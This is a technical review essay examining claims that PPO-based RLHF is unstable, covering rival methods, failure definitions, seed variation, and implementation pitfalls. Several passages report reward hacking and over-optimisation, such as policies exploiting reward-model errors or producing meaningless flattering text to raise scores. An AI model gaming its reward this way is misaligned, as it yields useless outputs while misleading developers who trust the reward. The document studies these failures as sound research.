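max(0, δ − log P(y⁺|x) + log P(y⁻|x)) − λ log P(y_ref|x)

The first part of the loss falls to zero once the log probability of the better summary exceeds that of the worse one by a margin δ, set to 1. The second part, weighted by λ, is the ordinary supervised loss on a good summary y_ref and keeps the model close to its starting point.

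| Paper | Complaint about PPO | PPO baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | "sensitive to hyperparameters", needs several models, hard to scale up | Three 7-billion-parameter starting models, with settings from the trlX software library | 27 wins for RRHF, 25 for PPO and 48 ties in human ratings |
| Dong and colleagues | "significantly less stable and less efficient" than supervised learning | A 7-billion-parameter model, with a search over three KL weights and two learning rates | Reward rose from 0.77 to 2.08 with PPO and to 2.29 with RAFT |
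| Zhao and colleagues | Complex tuning, "requiring niche expertise" | No PPO training; summaries from OpenAI's earlier 6-billion-parameter model | People preferred SLiC-HF in 66% or 56% of comparisons, depending on the version |

The dispute is hard to describe as one between industry and universities, because some of these papers came from companies. RAFT came from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, but Yuan and colleagues worked at Alibaba, one of them also at Tsinghua University, and Zhao and colleagues worked at Google.

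The RRHF results count slightly against the paper's complaint that PPO is sensitive to its settings. Yuan and colleagues took PPO settings that other developers had chosen for a different 6-billion-parameter model and applied them to three new starting models. The average reward rose each time, from −1.89 to −1.62 for LLaMA, from −1.18 to −1.03 for Alpaca, and from −1.46 to −1.25 for a version of Alpaca with further fine-tuning. A method extremely sensitive to its settings would probably have failed at least once. Still, three successes don't rule out considerable sensitivity, and the paper reports no PPO runs with other settings, which would have tested this directly.

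RRHF also over-optimised the reward when it worked more like PPO. In most of their experiments, Yuan and colleagues generated all the answers before training began. When they instead let the policy write new answers during training, the average reward jumped to 0.34, far above any other result, but the model had learned to produce friendly, meaningless text that thanked the user and offered more help. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 made the text normal again and lowered the reward to −0.86, which was still higher than with PPO or standard RRHF. However, the method now needed a reference model and a KL weight to tune, which Yuan and colleagues had set out to avoid.

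The RAFT comparison is harder to interpret because hardware limits affected the two methods differently. Dong and colleagues had eight graphics processors with 48 gigabytes of memory each, which wasn't enough for a full PPO run. They therefore used low-rank adaptation for PPO, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, whereas RAFT updated the whole model. They also had to use a 3-billion-parameter reward model, because PPO ran out of memory with a larger one.

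RAFT's lead also depended on the settings. When RAFT chose the best of eight answers instead of 32, at the same temperature and without a KL penalty, its average reward was 2.14, slightly below the 2.16 of a PPO model with a KL weight of 0.05. Human judges preferred the 32-answer version to PPO by 66 to 14 when PPO's KL weight was 0.1, but only by 44 to 32 when it was 0.05, with the remaining comparisons tied. PPO's quality varied with its KL weight, but both PPO models earned much higher rewards than the starting model.

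The one warning sign Dong and colleagues report about PPO is that its models' perplexity on the preferred answers in the data usually worsened quickly as the reward increased, while RAFT's stayed fairly steady. In the main results the difference was small, with perplexity rising from 3.78 to 4.16 under PPO and to 4.03 under RAFT. RAFT could also become unstable at high sampling temperatures, because the starting model sometimes wrote strange symbols that disrupted training.

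Zhao and colleagues considered PPO difficult to implement and tune correctly, so instead of running it they compared their summaries with those OpenAI had published from its own PPO model. Their version with a separate ranking model won 66% of the comparisons, although its policy had only 770 million parameters. But its summaries were longer, averaging 37 words against 33, and the two models did about equally well once length was taken into account. OpenAI's summaries came from a successful run, so the comparison can't show how often PPO fails.

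Zhao and colleagues present the claim that SLiC-HF is more stable as a conjecture. They argue that even a person would struggle to predict the quality of a summary from its first few words, so a critic's estimates are probably noisy. This is an intuitive version of the DPO paper's argument about the value function, and they did not measure the critic's errors.

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the simplest form of SLiC-HF, which trains directly on the human comparisons, produced summaries whose length kept increasing and didn't stabilize, even though the loss fell as expected. They had to use the ranking model to pick a good checkpoint. The form that trains on the model's own summaries did stabilize. They suspect the problem arose because the human comparisons contained summaries from other models. Anthropic and Nvidia had a similar problem when their reward models had to score unfamiliar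 text.

### Following the citations

Most of these papers state that PPO is difficult without citing a measurement. Rafailov and colleagues rely on their own theoretical argument. Yuan and colleagues refer to their experience with complicated code and tuning, and Zhao and colleagues simply describe the method as demanding. Such experience is some evidence of difficulty, but readers can't estimate a failure rate from it.

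Dong and colleagues cite *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) for the statement that PPO is less stable than supervised learning. That study tested REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, and contrastive minimum risk training, which compares the probabilities of a small sample of outputs. The reward in the translation experiments was BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a reference translation. The study didn't test PPO, human feedback or a general-purpose language model.

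Choshen and colleagues mainly object that these methods change the model too little. They simulated the choice of a single token from a vocabulary of 30,715, with starting probabilities from a real translation model. If the correct token was initially the second most likely, REINFORCE moved it to first place. If it was third or fourth, 100,000 steps were not enough to do so, and tokens that started lower hardly gained any probability even after a million steps. This is because REINFORCE learns only from tokens it samples, and it rarely samples unlikely ones.

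In a full German–English translation system, REINFORCE raised the BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73. But when Choshen and colleagues gave every output the same reward, BLEU still rose to 30.72. They suspected that much of the gain came from "peakiness", meaning that the model's most probable tokens had become even more probable. They described the small improvement as "very stable across metrics, trials and pretrained models". The study therefore supports the claim that reinforcement learning is inefficient, but provides little evidence that it is unstable.

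Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) challenged those findings in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They ran similar experiments three times each and found that a constant reward brought almost no improvement. Real rewards helped considerably when they adapted a translation model to a new kind of text. The table shows the average BLEU score and its standard deviation over the three runs.

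| Method | Average BLEU | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.35 | – |
| Basic policy gradient | 22.62 | 0.56 |
| With rewards rescaled to include negative values | 23.50 | 0.15 |
| With the average past reward subtracted | 24.53 | 0.26 |
| Minimum risk training, five samples | 27.08 | 0.09 |

These results come from repeated runs and include a measure of how much the runs differ, which the 2023 papers lack for PPO. The variation between runs was small compared with the improvement, and smaller still when the rewards had a suitable baseline or scale. That fits the DPO paper's argument about noisy updates, although three runs give only a rough estimate of variation. It also suggests that a simple fix can work without a critic, at least in translation.

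Reinforcement learning had a reputation for instability before RLHF was used for chatbots. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) wrote that instability made reinforcement learning challenging, especially with deep models and large datasets, but they used it to set a new record on a Chinese–English translation task. Industry reports on PPO similarly describe a good final model and some difficulty during training. Because Wu and colleagues studied translation systems, their results don't show how often PPO fails on a modern language model.

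Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) repeat the claim in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, listing "training instability" among the critical limitations of RLHF without a measurement or reference. They do cite earlier work for two related problems, reward hacking and mode collapse (where a policy produces only a narrow range of answers). Their own experiments compare variants of DPO. Elsewhere in the survey, they credit PPO with stabilising training by limiting the size of each update.

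One survey can't show how the papers of 2025 and 2026 as a whole treat the question. Some developers' reports from those years, including Nvidia's and Baidu's, contain new observations of specific conditions under which reinforcement learning becomes unstable. These reports don't measure how often PPO fails in general, so they can't confirm or refute the older claim.

### A method that few groups could use

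The case against PPO is much stronger on practicality than on instability. A method that works only for experts with a lot of hardware is of little use to most researchers, even if those experts rarely see a run fail. The RAFT team's memory problems are direct evidence that PPO is hard to use. So is the fact that Zhao and colleagues, at one of the world's best-equipped AI companies, compared against OpenAI's published summaries instead of building their own version of PPO.

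Zhao and colleagues also point out that PPO's four networks were all the same size in OpenAI's summarisation project, so PPO needed about four times as much memory for model weights as SLiC-HF. They add that PPO was slower because it had to update the policy after each batch of 512 summaries before generating the next, whereas SLiC-HF could generate about 800,000 summaries in parallel before training started.

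Long training times and instability make each other worse. The fastest PPO setting in the RAFT experiments took about 8.7 hours, compared with five to seven hours for RAFT. Trying all six combinations of KL weight and learning rate once would therefore have taken at least 52 hours on the same machine, with no repeats to check whether a bad result was due to chance. A group limited to those six runs could easily conclude that PPO was unstable when it had only chosen poor settings, and in either case it would have no usable model.

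DPO removed much of this barrier. *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, a late-2023 post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, reports that an open research team had already used DPO on a 70-billion-parameter model. Lambert attributes DPO's popularity to its simple implementation and says that PPO's true limits were unknown because it was so tricky to work with. He also warns against giving the optimiser too much credit, since he thinks Zephyr and Tulu, two of the best-known open models trained with DPO, succeeded because of their data and a search for good settings.

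DPO also needs tuning, although Rafailov and colleagues reported good results with almost none. According to Interconnects, successful DPO models used unusually low learning rates, such as 5 × 10⁻⁷. PPO did slightly better than DPO in an Nvidia comparison, but the learning rate for DPO was 18 times that, so DPO may have been the poorly tuned baseline. The developers of Starling, another open model, found PPO's settings hard to optimise but got strong results once they had good ones. Their preliminary DPO experiment brought no significant improvement. They thought this was probably because their starting model had already gone through similar preference training.

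## What counts as a failed or unstable run

Counting failed runs requires a definition of failure, but most papers that call PPO unstable don't give one. Across these papers, "unstable" refers to at least seven different problems.

| Problem | Measurement that detects it | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence | Losses or update sizes that grow without limit or become undefined | The engineer, usually at once |
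| Collapse | A sudden change in reward or answer length, and a look at sample answers | The engineer watching the run |
| Over-optimisation | Ratings from people or an independent judge, set against the reward model's scores | Evaluators, or users if nobody evaluates the model |
| No gain over the SFT model | Win rate against the SFT model on new prompts | Evaluators who kept the SFT model for comparison |
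| Lower score than a rival method | The same test applied to both methods | Researchers who ran both, and their readers |
| Large variation between seeds | Final scores of runs that differ only in the seed | A team that can afford to repeat a run |
| Sensitivity to settings | Final scores across a range of settings | Anyone who still has to find good settings |

A developer who already has working settings and a newcomer still searching for them could disagree about whether PPO is stable, even if both describe their experience accurately.

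### Divergence and collapse

Divergence is the easiest problem to agree on because the numerical computation fails. Collapse is less clear. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an abrupt, severe drop in average reward during training, using accuracy on separate problems as supporting evidence. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) also looks for a sudden drop in reward, along with shorter or incomplete answers.

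Zheng and colleagues use "pattern collapse" to mean the over-optimisation in their plain PPO run, where the reward rose rather than fell. An alarm triggered by a falling reward would not have caught it.

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) uses the term "alignment collapse" for a problem that builds up over several rounds of training, even though each round might look like a successful run. A developer retrains the reward model on the policy's answers, the policy exploits the reward model's errors, and the next round of retraining reinforces those errors.

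Whether a run counts as stable can also depend on when it ends. Song and colleagues call a run stable if it doesn't collapse before training ends. They studied GRPO, not PPO, in a set-up where the model that generates answers lags behind the one in training. Among the runs that collapsed, halving the learning rate roughly doubled the number of updates before the collapse. If a run collapsed after 400 updates, it would last about 800 at half the learning rate, and a team that stopped after 600 would record it as stable. A low enough learning rate prevented collapse throughout the experiments, but a team can't tell from one smooth run whether it has avoided a collapse or only postponed it. The success of Meta's short PPO stage for Llama 2-Chat is therefore weak evidence about longer runs.

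### Over-optimisation

To study over-optimisation, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a separate "gold" reward model in place of human judges and measured how its scores changed as training moved the policy away from its starting point. The gold score first rose and then fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) restates the curve for reinforcement learning as

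R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where R is the gain in gold score, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data.

Under this formula, a run can be over-optimised well before it becomes no better than the SFT model. The gain peaks at log d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero at log d = a/b. With natural logarithms, d is e (about 2.72) times as large at the second point as at the first, and the KL divergence, which is d², is about 7.4 times as large.

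Suppose the gain peaks at a KL divergence of 10. Any policy beyond that point is over-optimised, but it remains better than the starting model until the KL divergence reaches about 74. At 30, it still has 78% of the maximum gain. A team will consider this run a failure if it compares the policy with its own best checkpoint, but a success if it compares the policy with the SFT model. The team can also recover by going back to an earlier checkpoint, if it saved one.

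The KL divergence at which the peak occurs varies between projects. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that it must depend on how many human comparisons were used to train the reward model. A KL divergence that is harmless for a developer with many comparisons may be too large for a group with few.

Over-optimisation isn't specific to PPO either. In the 2024 paper on direct alignment algorithms, a family that includes DPO, these methods followed the same curve when GPT-4 win rates replaced the gold score. Anyone who counts over-optimisation as a failure of PPO should therefore count it as a failure of DPO too.

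### Tencent's wider definition

A run can avoid all the numerical problems and still not improve the model. In the simplest case, the reward doesn't rise. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of answer length in RLHF, calls this "convergence failure" and reports that it often happened when the reward included a penalty for long answers. This failure is visible in the reward curve. If the reward rises but the answers don't improve, detecting the failure requires comparing them with the SFT model's answers.

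In *Stabilizing RLHF through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal*, Peng, Song and colleagues (2023) at Tencent count both reward hacking and catastrophic forgetting as "instabilities". Catastrophic forgetting means losing skills the model had after supervised fine-tuning. They write that such problems usually appear even with careful settings and lead to "recurring failures", but they don't say how many runs failed.

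In their main experiment, Peng and colleagues trained a 176-billion-parameter policy with ordinary PPO for 100 steps, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model. They then had GPT-4 compare the policy's answers with the SFT model's. On the main test set of 2,623 prompts, the PPO model won 12.72% of comparisons, lost 12.62% and tied the rest, a difference of about three prompts between wins and losses. On another set, which they had built to measure forgetting, it won 16.87% and lost 29.28%. The reward rose during training while the win rate fell.

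A developer would have had good reason not to use this model, but the run finished and its reward curve looked healthy. Calling it unstable groups it with InstructGPT's diverged runs, although the two problems need different remedies. A lower learning rate was enough to prevent divergence in OpenAI's tests. Peng and colleagues changed the reward instead. Their original reward model gave very different average scores to different kinds of task, such as programming and question answering, which could lead the policy to answer ordinary questions in the style of a programming task. Their new "advantage model" kept scores in a similar range across tasks. They also continued supervised training on selected high-scoring answers from the model itself, to preserve its earlier skills.

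With both changes, the PPO model won 15.78% and lost 9.77% on the main test set, and won 10.30% and lost 7.95% on the forgetting set. These improvements are moderate, and Peng and colleagues report only one result per version, with no measure of variation between seeds.

The wide definition is reasonable for a team that wants a usable model, since a model that has forgotten its skills may be as useless as one that diverged. But differing definitions cause trouble when readers compare failure rates. InstructGPT's learning-rate scan recorded only divergence, so a failure rate based on it would leave out every problem that Peng and colleagues describe. A still wider definition would include finished models that miss a company's release standard. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra missed OpenAI's standard in alignment tests in September 2026, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of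 new model over safety concerns*, but OpenAI's explanation concerned the model's behaviour and gives no reason to blame PPO or any other training method.

### Variation between seeds

Some of the best tools for measuring reliability come from work on games and simulated robots. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) separates fluctuations within a run from differences between runs. It also distinguishes the usual spread of results from the risk of a very bad one. For the spread, it uses the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles), and for the risk, it uses the conditional value at risk (the average of the worst results, such as the worst 20%).

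Suppose a team does ten runs, of which eight produce a model with a 60% win rate and two produce one with a 10% win rate. The median is 60%, the interquartile range is zero because the middle half of the runs have the same win rate, and the average of the worst fifth is 10%. A paper that gave only the median and the interquartile range would make the method look perfectly dependable, although one run in five had failed. Chan and colleagues note that results in reinforcement learning often do form two clusters, one near the starting level and one near the final level. In their own tests, which included PPO on simulated control tasks, the algorithms with the best median scores were not always the most reliable.

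Language-model papers rarely include enough runs for such measures. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in the seed. The standard deviation across runs was 4.4 percentage points, larger than the effect of any change to the data or method in the study. With only three runs, that estimate is very uncertain, and its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

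How much the runs appeared to vary also depended on what was measured. The share of answers missing the final line that the instructions asked for ranged from 3% to 41% across the three runs, but all three models consistently reasoned in the intended language. A team that checked only the language would have found no variation between seeds.

Other projects have found much smaller differences between runs. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on programming problems, and the standard deviation over three seeds was about 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion parameters and no more than 0.5 at 32 billion. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) used three runs to estimate an error margin of ±0.02 for the final pass rate, and used it to decide which differences between methods were real. None of these projects trained on human preferences,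 so their numbers don't carry over to PPO-based RLHF. But the 2023 comparisons between PPO and its rivals could have used an error margin like this.

### Sensitivity to settings

Sensitivity has a precise definition in Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*. It is the average score with the best settings for each task, minus the average score with the best single choice of settings for all tasks:

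Φ = average over tasks of [ max over h of Γ(e, h) ] − max over h of [ average over tasks of Γ(e, h) ]

Γ(e, h) is the score on task e with settings h, rescaled so that scores on different tasks are comparable.

For example, settings A score 0.9 on one task and 0.3 on another, while settings B score 0.6 and 0.8. A team that tunes for each task separately uses A for the first and B for the second, and averages 0.85. If it has to use the same settings for both, it does best with B, which averages 0.7. The sensitivity is the difference between the two averages, 0.15.

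Adkins and colleagues ran PPO more than 4.3 million times on simulated robots to compare ways of normalising the algorithm's inputs and training signals. The versions that raised PPO's tuned score also made it more sensitive to its hyperparameters. A paper reporting only the tuned scores would have presented these changes as pure improvements.

This definition measures how much a team gains by retuning for each new task, which isn't quite what a newcomer to RLHF needs to know. A method that worked on every task with one particular choice of settings and failed with all others would have a sensitivity of zero, but it would be very hard to use for anyone who didn't know those settings. The share of reasonable settings that lead to a usable model would be more informative for a newcomer.

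### One set of runs, several failure counts

Most teams publish only their successful runs. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) also includes failures, so its runs can be used to test these definitions. The paper reproduces OpenAI's earlier work on summarising Reddit posts. It reports 12 PPO runs, four seeds at each of three model sizes (1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters), all with the same learning rate. Each seed had its own SFT model and reward model, so the differences between seeds reflect the whole procedure and not PPO alone.

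When GPT-3.5 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones, it picked those of the best 6.9-billion-parameter model nearly 80% of the time. Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs went badly wrong. Their KL divergence from the SFT model reached about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 picked their summaries less than 20% of the time. In one example, the policy wrote whole sentences without spaces between the words.

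Both runs had a higher reward than normal, even after the KL penalty. With β = 0.05, a KL divergence of 50 lowers the reward by 2.5 points and one of 85 lowers it by 4.25. The 1-billion-parameter reward models' scores on the validation data ranged from about −5.5 to 8.3, which leaves room for a gain in score to outweigh the penalty. If a policy raised its average score by 6 points and had a penalty of 4.25, its reward would still rise by 1.75 points. PPO had therefore succeeded at raising the penalized reward, and an engineer who watched only the reward would have seen no problem.

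The KL curve would have given a better warning. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so a KL divergence of 85 is at least 1.6 per token. This means the policy gave the tokens it wrote, by geometric mean, at least five times the probability that the SFT model gave them. Still, Anthropic's runs showed that no fixed KL limit can define failure for every project.

The number of failures among the 12 runs depends on the definition:

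| Definition | Failures | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence | None reported | All 12 runs produced a final model |
| Collapse, meaning a sudden drop in reward | None reported | The two bad runs had a high reward |
| Over-optimisation | 2 | High reward, but a win rate below 20% |
| No gain over the SFT model | Probably 2 | Huang and colleagues plot the SFT models' win rates without listing them |
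| Lower score than a rival | Up to 4 | They credit only their two larger sizes with outperforming OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter model |
| Variation between seeds | No count | This describes a group of runs, and was clearly large at 1 billion parameters |
| Sensitivity to settings | No count | All runs used one learning rate |

None of the 12 runs diverged, but half of the smallest models were ruined, so supporters and critics of PPO could both cite these results accurately. If Huang and colleagues had published only the best seed at each model size, readers would have seen three successes and no failures.

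The two bad runs count as over-optimised partly because GPT-3.5 was the judge. The 1-billion-parameter reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, which is less than chance, while the larger ones agreed on 73% and 77%. But the 1-billion-parameter models matched human choices in the validation data 63% of the time, close to the larger models' 67% and 69%. GPT-3.5 may therefore have marked the smallest policies down for qualities that people would have liked. That could explain a somewhat low win rate, but it is unlikely to explain a preference against text without spaces.

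### How much 12 runs can show

Two failures in 12 runs is a rate of 17%, but the exact 95% interval for the true rate goes from about 2% to 48%. The data therefore fit both a method that almost always works and one that fails nearly half the time. If the true rate were 48%, 12 runs would produce two or fewer failures only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 2%, they would produce two or more about as rarely.

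This calculation also assumes that all 12 runs had the same chance of failing, which is doubtful. Both failures were among the smallest models, whose reward models had much less in common with the judge. The pooled rate of 17% describes an equal mixture of three model sizes, and no team trains such a mixture. Separating the sizes is more honest but leaves even less data:

| Runs | Failures | Exact 95% interval for the failure rate |
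|---|---|---|
| All sizes | 2 of 12 | 2% to 48% |
| 1 billion parameters | 2 of 4 | 7% to 93% |
| 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters | 0 of 8 | 0% to 37% |
| 6.9 billion parameters | 0 of 4 | 0% to 60% |

Eight successes in a row are thus compatible with a failure rate of more than one in three. The counts also don't prove that model size affects the chance of failure. If every run had been equally likely to fail, both failures would have been among the four smallest models about 9% of the time. The low agreement between those models' reward models and GPT-3.5 is a stronger reason than the counts to treat the sizes separately.

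By the same method, OpenAI's three InstructGPT seeds are consistent with a divergence rate of up to 71%. To bring the upper limit below 10%, a team would need 36 runs with the same settings, none of which diverged.

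## Implementation details that change whether PPO works

Even 36 runs would measure the failure rate of only one program. PPO's equations leave many choices to the programmer, so two teams can both follow them correctly and still write software that behaves very differently.

### The code behind PPO's early success

Researchers noticed this problem before PPO became common for language models. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared PPO with its predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO). TRPO explicitly limits the KL divergence between one policy and the next. PPO replaces that limit with clipping, which is easier to compute, and many researchers credited clipping for PPO's better results.

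But OpenAI's standard PPO code also contained nine changes that the PPO paper barely described or left out, and that the TRPO programs used for comparison lacked. For example, the code divided rewards by a running measure of their spread, chose the networks' initial weights in a special way and sometimes lowered the learning rate during training. It also clipped the critic's loss:

L = max[ (V − V_target)², (clip(V, V_old − ε, V_old + ε) − V_target)² ]

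Here V is the critic's new prediction, V_old is its prediction before the update, and V_target is the value it should learn. Suppose the old prediction is 0.4, the target is 0.97 and ε is 0.2. Once the new prediction reaches 0.6, moving it closer to the target no longer lowers the loss, so this example stops contributing to the update. If all rewards were ten times as large, the critic would have to move from 4 to 9.7, but the limit would still be 0.2 per batch. This clipping can therefore be harmless or severe, depending on how the program scales rewards.

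Engstrom and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of four of these changes on two simulated walking robots. They trained each combination with five random seeds at several learning rates and kept the best rate. Scaling the rewards, changing the initial weights and lowering the learning rate each had a large effect, and PPO needed all three to reach its highest rewards. They also found that removing the extra changes from PPO and adding similar ones to TRPO affected performance much more than switching between the two algorithms.

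Clipping only weakly limits how far the policy moves. In the robot experiments, the largest ratios of new to old probabilities consistently exceeded PPO's limit, even in runs with good settings. The ratio is 1 before the first update on a batch, so clipping has no effect on that update. How far the policy moves depends on the learning rate and the optimiser. Engstrom and colleagues suspect this dependence on the optimiser is one reason PPO is so sensitive to its settings.

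Some of the nine changes, such as rescaling a robot's sensor measurements, have no obvious use in a language model. But the results of comparing PPO with DPO still depend on how each algorithm is implemented. If the PPO implementation lacks an important detail, PPO can look worse than it is.

### Probabilities that change before the policy does

PPO's ratio should start at 1 because the policy that generated the answer and the policy about to be trained on it are still identical. Dropout, a common training technique, switches off a random selection of a network's units on each pass to discourage the network from relying too heavily on any one of them. Two passes over the same text then give different probabilities even with the same weights, which moves the starting ratio away from 1.

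Suppose a token had probability 0.10 when the policy generated it, and a second pass with different units switched off by dropout gives 0.13. The ratio is 1.3 before any learning. If the token has a positive advantage, PPO's clipping stops it from contributing to the update, even though the policy has not learned from it yet. If the advantage is negative, the token counts 1.3 times as much as it should.

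Dropout also disturbs the KL penalty. At the start of training the policy is a copy of the reference model, so the KL divergence between them should be zero, but dropout makes their output probabilities differ. Huang and colleagues turn dropout off for both reasons, and do the same in supervised fine-tuning and reward-model training for consistency.

The symptoms they wanted to avoid resemble those reported in *Reflect-RL* (Zhou, Du and Li, 2024). Zhou, Du and Li trained GPT-2 XL, a 1.56-billion-parameter model, on tasks that require a series of decisions, such as finding a file or driving a taxi in a simple game. PPO training was "constantly unstable", with sudden drops in reward. They thought the critic lagged behind the changing policy, but they mainly blamed randomness in the language model, which made the probability ratio unreliable and came from dropout, differences in padding between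 batches, and top-p and top-k sampling.

Top-p and top-k restrict the next token to the most likely candidates. Top-p at 0.9 keeps just enough candidates to cover 90% of the total probability, then scales their probabilities up to add up to 1. A token with probability 0.18 then has probability 0.20. If a program stores 0.20 as the old probability but later computes the new one without this restriction, the ratio starts at 0.9. Zhou and colleagues don't describe their error in this much detail, but this is one way sampling settings could cause it.

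Padding is a less likely cause if the program handles it properly. Huang and colleagues found that moving the padding from one side of the text to the other changed a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model's average score by only about 0.0005. But they measured reward scores, and the ratio for a very unlikely token may be more sensitive to padding.

Zhou and colleagues blamed dropout for an unstable ratio, and Huang and colleagues switched it off to prevent one. The match is suggestive, but neither paper tested the connection by training the same model with and without dropout. They also used different models and very different tasks. A critic has difficulty predicting returns over long series of decisions with rare rewards, so PPO might have failed on the *Reflect-RL* tasks even with a correct ratio.

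A team can check its code by computing the ratios before the first update. If dropout is off and the same software computes both sets of probabilities, every ratio should be 1, apart from tiny rounding errors. A larger difference points to a bug, which the team can find before paying for a full run.

### Answers that never end

A language model ends an answer by producing a special end-of-text token. It learns to do this during supervised fine-tuning, where each example answer ends with that token. The training software processes several examples at once and adds padding tokens to the shorter ones so that all are the same length. It excludes the padding from the loss so that the model doesn't learn to produce it.

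Many programs use the end-of-text token as padding. When they exclude padding from the training loss, they also exclude the real end of each answer, so the model isn't trained to stop. Huang and colleagues warn that such a model often keeps writing until it reaches the length limit, and that this could worsen RLHF's tendency to produce long answers. They use a separate padding token, and their final models always learned to end their summaries. The mistake happens during supervised fine-tuning, but a team may notice it only when the PPO run produces answers that don't stop before the length limit, and then blame PPO.

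The same shortcut can make the program read the wrong reward. A reward model computes a number at every token, but its training uses only the number at the end-of-text token. Huang and colleagues find that token by looking for the first padding token and going back one place. If the end-of-text token is also the padding token, this search finds the last word instead.

The reward model's outputs at positions other than the end token have no reliable meaning. In one example from a 1-billion-parameter reward model, the output was −4.87 at the first token of a summary, fell as low as −7.04 in the middle, and reached 0.65 at the end token. Most of the low numbers are outputs that training never adjusted, so they don't mean that the summary was bad. An answer cut off at the length limit has no end token and therefore no defined reward. If a program reads the last number anyway, it gives PPO an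 arbitrary score to learn from.

The usual remedy is to give every unfinished answer a fixed low reward. Huang and colleagues used −1 because they suspected OpenAI had done the same in its summarisation project. They had noticed that OpenAI's released model always finished its summaries within 48 tokens, and an earlier OpenAI project had used a similar rule.

Whether −1 is a punishment depends on how the reward model scores finished summaries. Huang and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0, but two of the SFT summaries they print scored −3.4 and −4.0, lower than the −1 an unfinished summary would get. Early in training, the rule could therefore reward a weak policy for not finishing, although their models did learn to finish.

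A much lower number avoids this problem. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) recommends a large negative reward such as −10. But if the program also normalises its training signal, such a low reward shrinks the differences between the other answers. In a batch of ten answers where nine score about 1 and the tenth gets −10, the standard deviation is 3.3, so dividing by it reduces a one-point difference between two finished answers to 0.3. As long as many answers are unfinished, PPO mostly learns to stop in time and learns less about what makes an answer good.

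### Where the critic starts

A critic built by adding an output layer with random weights to the SFT model starts out making random predictions. PPO uses these predictions to compute advantages, so the first updates can push the policy in directions that have little to do with quality. Initialising the critic from the reward model should help, because that network has already learned to score answers by quality.

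Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared two starting points for the critic while building *AlpacaFarm*, a low-cost simulator for RLHF research that uses language models in place of human judges. In preliminary experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, starting the critic from the reward model worked much better than starting it from the SFT model. They measured success by the reward PPO reached, so the test doesn't show whether the answers improved equally.

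Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, found in their experiments that both starting points led to similar outcomes and that the choice mainly affected early training. They also point out that the reward model has a weakness as a starting point because it has learned to judge complete answers, while the critic has to make a prediction at every token. The reward model's meaningless scores in the middle of an answer are an example of this mismatch.

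They found it more helpful to train the critic alone before letting PPO change the policy. This can reduce the effect of a poor starting point, because the critic's predictions are already somewhat useful when the policy makes its first update. The two projects also used different data, learning rates and other settings, so their results don't directly conflict. Starting PPO with a random critic that has had no time to learn is risky, but using the reward model isn't the only way to avoid that risk.

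### Normalising advantages

Most PPO implementations normalise the advantages by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. This keeps updates at a similar size when the reward scale changes. An implementation can calculate the average and standard deviation over the whole batch of answers or separately for each minibatch, the smaller group of answers used for one update.

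Normalising advantages separately within each minibatch can reverse an advantage's sign when the minibatch is small. Suppose four answers have advantages of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 (real programs calculate one per token). All four were slightly better than the critic expected. Their average is 0.2 and their standard deviation is 0.07, so normalising them gives −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. PPO then pushes the first answer's probability down as hard as it pushes the last one's up. If the advantages were instead normalised across the whole batch, and that batch had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, these four would stay the same and PPO would make all four answers a little more likely.

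Dubois and colleagues started from an existing PPO program for language models that normalised within each minibatch. They found this made training unstable when the minibatches were small, so they normalised across all 512 answers in the batch instead. Their PPO model then won 55% of comparisons with an OpenAI model called Davinci003, compared with 44% for the SFT model. They had also changed the critic's starting point and tuned the settings, so the normalisation accounts for only part of the gain.

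The two methods give the same result when every update uses the whole batch. This would be true for Huang and colleagues, whose settings list one minibatch per batch of 512 summaries. A group with less memory might copy their other settings but split the batch into many minibatches, and it would then be running a different version of PPO even if it used the same code.

Normalisation can also change the finished model without making training unstable. When Huang and colleagues normalised the rewards as well, leaving their mean unchanged, the model wrote shorter summaries and GPT-3.5 preferred them less often. The gap in preference nearly vanished when the researchers compared summaries of similar length.

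### "Secrets of RLHF" and the PPO-max recipe

Zheng and colleagues, from Fudan University and ByteDance, ran the most systematic study of these choices. They began with the plain PPO run whose reward rose while its answers failed to improve, then added known techniques, mostly one at a time, and compared the training curves. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model, and the prompts were 20,000 requests for help and 8,000 designed to test harmlessness.

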